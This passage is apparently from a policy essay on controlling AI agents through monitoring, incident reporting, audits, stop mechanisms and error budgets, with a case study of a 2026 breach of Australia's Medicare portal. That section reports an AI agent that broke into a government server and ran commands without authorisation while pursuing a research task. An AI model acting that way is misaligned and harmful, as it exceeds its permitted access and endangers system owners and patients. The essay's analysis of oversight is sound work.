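Only some of these rules are in force. The EU's rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Article 14 was due to apply from the same day, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier delayed the high-risk rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028.

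| Rule | Sensor | Decision rule | Response | Timing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US access before release | Government tests | Not public | Ask the company to change or delay the model | Up to 30 days before release | Voluntary |
| Amodei's wait | Tests during the wait | Hold back any much stronger model | Keep it from helping to build the next | 60 to 90 days before that use | Proposed |
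| EU incident reports | The company's own monitoring | Report serious incidents | The company investigates, and the EU can demand changes | 2 to 15 days after the company finds out | In force for general-purpose models |
| SB 53 incident reports | The company's own monitoring | Report critical safety incidents | Left to the company | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours | In force |
| Article 14 oversight | The person overseeing the system | That person's judgement | Reject a decision or stop the system | No limit set | Starts in December 2027 |

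The timing for the two American plans is lead time, whereas the timing for the incident reports is a delay that doesn't include the time the company takes to notice the incident.

The wait Amodei proposes would also slow down the system being regulated. If every much stronger model had to wait 90 days, there could be at most four such steps a year, so an agency that took three months to respond would be only about one step behind. The law would need a good definition of "much stronger", or a company could take several smaller steps that each fell just short of the definition.

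Some of these loops are incomplete. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that a legal condition works as an essential variable only if somebody can measure it, a channel carries the measurement, and a decision rule connects it to an intervention. SB 53 sends reports to a state office but gives that office no power to stop a model. The US framework has no published decision rule, so outsiders can't tell what test result would delay a release.

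Reports also depend on knowing what caused the harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the EU reporting duty applies where a company can establish a causal link to its system or model. This link is difficult to establish when a model, its tools and several companies' settings cause the harm together.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament.

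The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian body, it found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of some program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
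| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia's staff notice the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office hears | 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI sent its warning to an address for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. But most of the delay came earlier. OpenAI found the breach only when it looked back through billions of training and evaluation runs, then waited at least 29 days to tell the agency. Even a strict 15-day deadline, counted from 12 August, would have brought the email forward by only two weeks.

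The American plans would probably not have prevented the breach either. The agent ran on an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). OpenAI was still training and evaluating its models when the breach happened, according to its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). A check before release doesn't cover what a model does during training, and Amodei's wait applies to models that help build other models. SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe.

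A large number of agents could do much more in the same time. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each agent tries to enter one new website an hour, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The agents would break into one site an hour, which comes to nearly 2,000 sites if the company took 83 days to warn anyone, but only about three if it noticed and stopped them within three hours. The success rate is invented, but whatever the true rate is, the number of victims grows in proportion to the delay.

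OpenAI's delay wasn't unusual for an institution. Australian government agencies were taking three months to report data breaches, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026).

Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed the government's response in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The review criticises the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure. It also finds that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, so they were poorly suited to recognising something new. It recommends that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety problems, including misaligned behaviour, within a set time.

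The Australian government has since said it will make companies report AI breaches and will create a regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. A reporting deadline would shorten the second part of the delay, when OpenAI knew about the breach but hadn't told Australia. To shorten the first part, the law would also have to make companies monitor their training runs as they happen.

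### Why an audit cannot be the only sensor

Janssen concludes that an audit as the only form of oversight is in the "wrong class" for AI agents, because it happens once while they keep producing new behaviour. An agent chooses its own route through each task, so what an auditor sees it do in March may be a poor guide to what it does in April. A yearly audit would be cheaper than constant monitoring, and it suits many machines, such as a payroll program that calculates tax the same way every month until somebody changes it.

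Janssen is right to describe this as an application of Ashby's law rather than a proof, because a yearly audit could be enough for agents whose mistakes were always small and slow. For faster agents, the simpler objection to a yearly audit is delay. If a fault can start at any time of year, it continues for six months on average before the next audit.

Audits that rely on sampling can also miss violations. If 0.3 per cent of all runs broke the rules, auditors who checked 1,000 runs at random would still have a 5 per cent chance of finding no violations. A company with 10,000 runs a day could therefore pass such an audit while committing about 30 violations a day. Even this estimate assumes that the agents keep receiving the same kinds of task.

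Constant logging removes most of the delay, but the logs may not show whether a rule was broken. In one of Janssen's examples, a company lets agent A read confidential documents about a deal and agent B send messages to its trading desk. Both actions are allowed. The company breaks the rules only if information from the documents reaches the traders. A log that lists each action, its time and whether the agent had permission can't show whether that happened.

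Answering the question requires a log with labels showing that the documents were confidential and that the message went to traders, and a link showing whether the message drew on the documents. Whether a person could have intervened is a different legal question, and answering it requires a record of who had the authority to stop the agent and how long they had to do it.

These additions are necessary but not sufficient, because a well-labelled record can still be false or incomplete. They also can't track information that disappears inside a model or that a person copies from one screen to another. Janssen plans to test the argument by giving three panels of experts the same cases with different kinds of record, but has not yet published results, so it isn't clear how often experts could work out the answer from an ordinary log and some background knowledge.

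Audits are still useful for things that change slowly. A yearly visit can show whether a company has a working stop button, who may press it, and whether any setting lets new agents run without a monitor.

### What the CASE framework takes from Beer

Even with better records, people have more to read than they can manage. Beer faced the same problem with managers. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) adapts his methods for companies that run many agents. It uses control theory for single agents, complex adaptive systems theory for groups of agents, cybernetics for the people who supervise them, and engineering operations for the whole fleet. Beer's ideas appear mainly in the part about supervision.

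The framework takes attenuation and amplification from Beer. Software attenuates by sorting and summarising what the agents do, so that people see only the exceptions, and other tools amplify by letting one person's decision apply to many agents. Each team also supervises its own agents within limits that the company sets, like the units in Beer's model.

CASE turns Beer's algedonic alarm into an alert that goes straight to a senior executive. It leaves out the time Beer gave a unit to solve the problem first. Omitting that time makes sense when harm spreads in minutes, but the executive will also hear about problems the team could have fixed alone.

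Telukunta and colleagues turn the argument into a condition for deployment:

human variety × G ≥ agents' variety

where G is how far software multiplies what people can supervise. The condition has to hold at the busiest moment, and a company that can't meet it should not deploy the agents. If the 50 reviewers in the earlier calculation had to cover everything that 10,000 agents wrote, G would have to be about 700. But the condition counts all the agents' behaviour, including the great majority that needs no response, so it repeats the popular overstatement of Ashby's law.

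A second formula has the opposite fault. It requires that

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

where H(O) is the entropy of the overseers' responses and H(A) that of the agents' behaviour. The right-hand side is the mutual information between the two, which can never be larger than H(O). Every overseer therefore passes the test, including one who is asleep.

The evidence for the framework is also weaker than its formulas suggest. Telukunta and colleagues used a language model to classify 62 documented failures of AI agents, with the first author settling disagreements, and found that 51 involved more than one of the framework's four parts. They also found no mechanism for controlling interactions between agents in any of 35 publicly described deployments. But they counted anything a company hadn't published as missing, and companies may have controls they don't describe in public.

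A more practical proposal comes from software engineering. A company decides how many bad decisions it can accept, such as 1,000 in every million. As the agents use up this *error budget*, they lose permission to act without approval. This applies error control to the agents' freedom. Its weakness is that every error counts the same, even though a shop might survive 1,000 wrong refunds and a hospital might not survive one deletion of all its records.

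### When stopping and undoing fail

Error control needs a response that works. Gardhouse and colleagues explain why the two obvious responses, stopping the agent and undoing what it did, may both fail. An emergency stop needs a trigger specified in advance, which is hard when agents work in situations nobody anticipated. Undoing an action, or *rollback*, needs a safe earlier state to return to, and some actions leave none.

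The first difficulty is greatest when the trigger is a list of causes. An outcome can also trigger a stop, as when unusual data traffic led AISI's staff to halt their hacking exercise. Someone still has to choose the outcome and the threshold, and some data will have left before the alarm goes off.

Stopping a system can also do damage. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and has deleted some old copies before writing the new ones. Halting it then could lose the records. Article 14 calls for a stop button that brings a system to a halt "in a safe state", but an agent in the middle of a task may have no such state. A company could provide a safe state by having the agent keep each old copy until it has checked the new one.

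When an action can't be undone, another action may offset it, which the CASE framework calls compensating rollback. For example, a shop can refund a mistaken payment. Some actions can't be offset this way, such as revealing a private message, because a company can't make somebody forget it.

The law may not ensure that anyone uses these tools. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them for oversight, but doesn't clearly require the organisations using them to put those oversight measures into practice. An organisation could therefore run an agent with a good stop button and never test it. These organisations do still have to assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and suspend it when certain risks arise.

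### A rule for choosing

Whether error control is enough depends on how much harm builds up before the response takes effect. Suppose harm builds up at a steady rate *r*, the response takes a time *d*, and people will tolerate a total harm of at most *L*. Then error control can work only if

r × d ≤ L

If the harm instead multiplies by a factor *a* each day, starting from a size *x* when somebody first notices it, the condition after *d* days is

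x × a^d ≤ L

In both cases *d* has to include the time it takes to notice the harm, unless *x* already allows for it. The regulator also needs a response that can reverse the harm, or at least stop it from growing.

This suggests using error control where the harm is visible, graded and correctable within the loop's delay. Otherwise, the alternatives are to act on the cause, if somebody can identify it in time, or to limit in advance how much harm is possible.

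Error control suits mistaken refunds because they show up in the accounts, they add up gradually, and the shop can ask for some of the money back. Suppose a shop lets agents issue refunds and can bear a loss of $10,000. If a person checks the accounts once a day, the shop can safely let the agents refund up to $10,000 a day. Hourly checks would let it raise the limit to $10,000 an hour, which is 24 times as much. Checking more often lets the shop give the agents more freedom without risking a larger loss.

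Access to health records has to be limited in advance, because nobody can reverse a theft. Suppose a server releases at most 100 records an hour to any visitor. A thief detected after three hours gets up to 300 records, while one detected after 83 days gets up to about 199,000. If even one stolen record is too many, the owner has to keep the records off any server that the public can reach. PM&C similarly recommends limiting internet-facing systems where possible. An agency can do this without predicting that an AI agent will be the next intruder.

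If a model could help somebody make a dangerous virus, it is better to act on the cause than to wait for an error, because the first visible error might be a group of patients. If infections doubled every three days and an effective response took 30 days, the outbreak would grow about a thousandfold in that time. Testers know this danger in advance, so they can look for it during a 30-day period before release. This testing matters most if the company plans to let anyone download the model, because it can't recall the copies.

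These harms can also change category when either the harm or the loop that deals with it changes. If the refund agents could empty the shop's bank account in a second, a daily check would come too late and the shop would need a spending limit. If the server raised an alarm at the first unusual request, it might be safe to let visitors read less sensitive records more quickly.

### Harms that nobody has foreseen

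The main objection to this rule is that it relies on foresight to prevent irreversible harms, which are often the hardest to foresee. People learn about many dangers from earlier cases, but a sufficiently destructive first case leaves nobody to learn from it. A regulator can test for a dangerous virus because biologists already know about viruses, but it can't test for a danger that nobody has thought of.

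Limits set in advance are a partial answer, since they don't require anyone to know the cause of a harm. An agent with no internet connection can't break into a government website by any method. But whoever sets the limits still has to guess which connections and permissions matter. AISI's isolated machines had a route to the open internet because the agents needed to download tools.

A company can also release an agent in stages, one of the controls that Telukunta and colleagues list. Suppose it gives a new agent to 1 per cent of its customers and waits longer than it usually takes to notice and fix problems before expanding the release. If the harm is proportional to the number of users, the damage will be only 1 per cent of what a full release would have caused. But this doesn't help if one user is enough to cause a disaster. It may also miss harms that appear only in large populations,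 such as 10,000 agents jamming a job queue that 100 could share without trouble.

Near misses can help regulators act before irreversible harm, which often follows smaller failures that people can still correct. The agent in the Medicare portal read program settings but, as far as OpenAI could tell, no patients' records. A regulator that treats unauthorised access as the error gets an earlier signal than one that waits for stolen records, just as Ashby's incubator gets an early signal from the air temperature.

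This is a good reason to require companies to report misaligned behaviour as well as serious harm, as PM&C suggests. The agency would receive far more reports and would have to sort them quickly, or a real warning could go unread, as OpenAI's email did. Companies might also search less thoroughly if every discovery led to a penalty. Punishing late reports more heavily than prompt ones would reduce the incentive to search less.

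Some irreversible harms may come from a single event that nobody imagined, with no near miss beforehand. Broad limits on what agents can do are the main defence left against these harms, but nobody can use the rule to decide how strict the limits should be, because nobody has an estimate of *r*. Companies would notice the drawbacks of strict limits every day. If the disaster never happened, they wouldn't know whether the limits had prevented it or had never been necessary.
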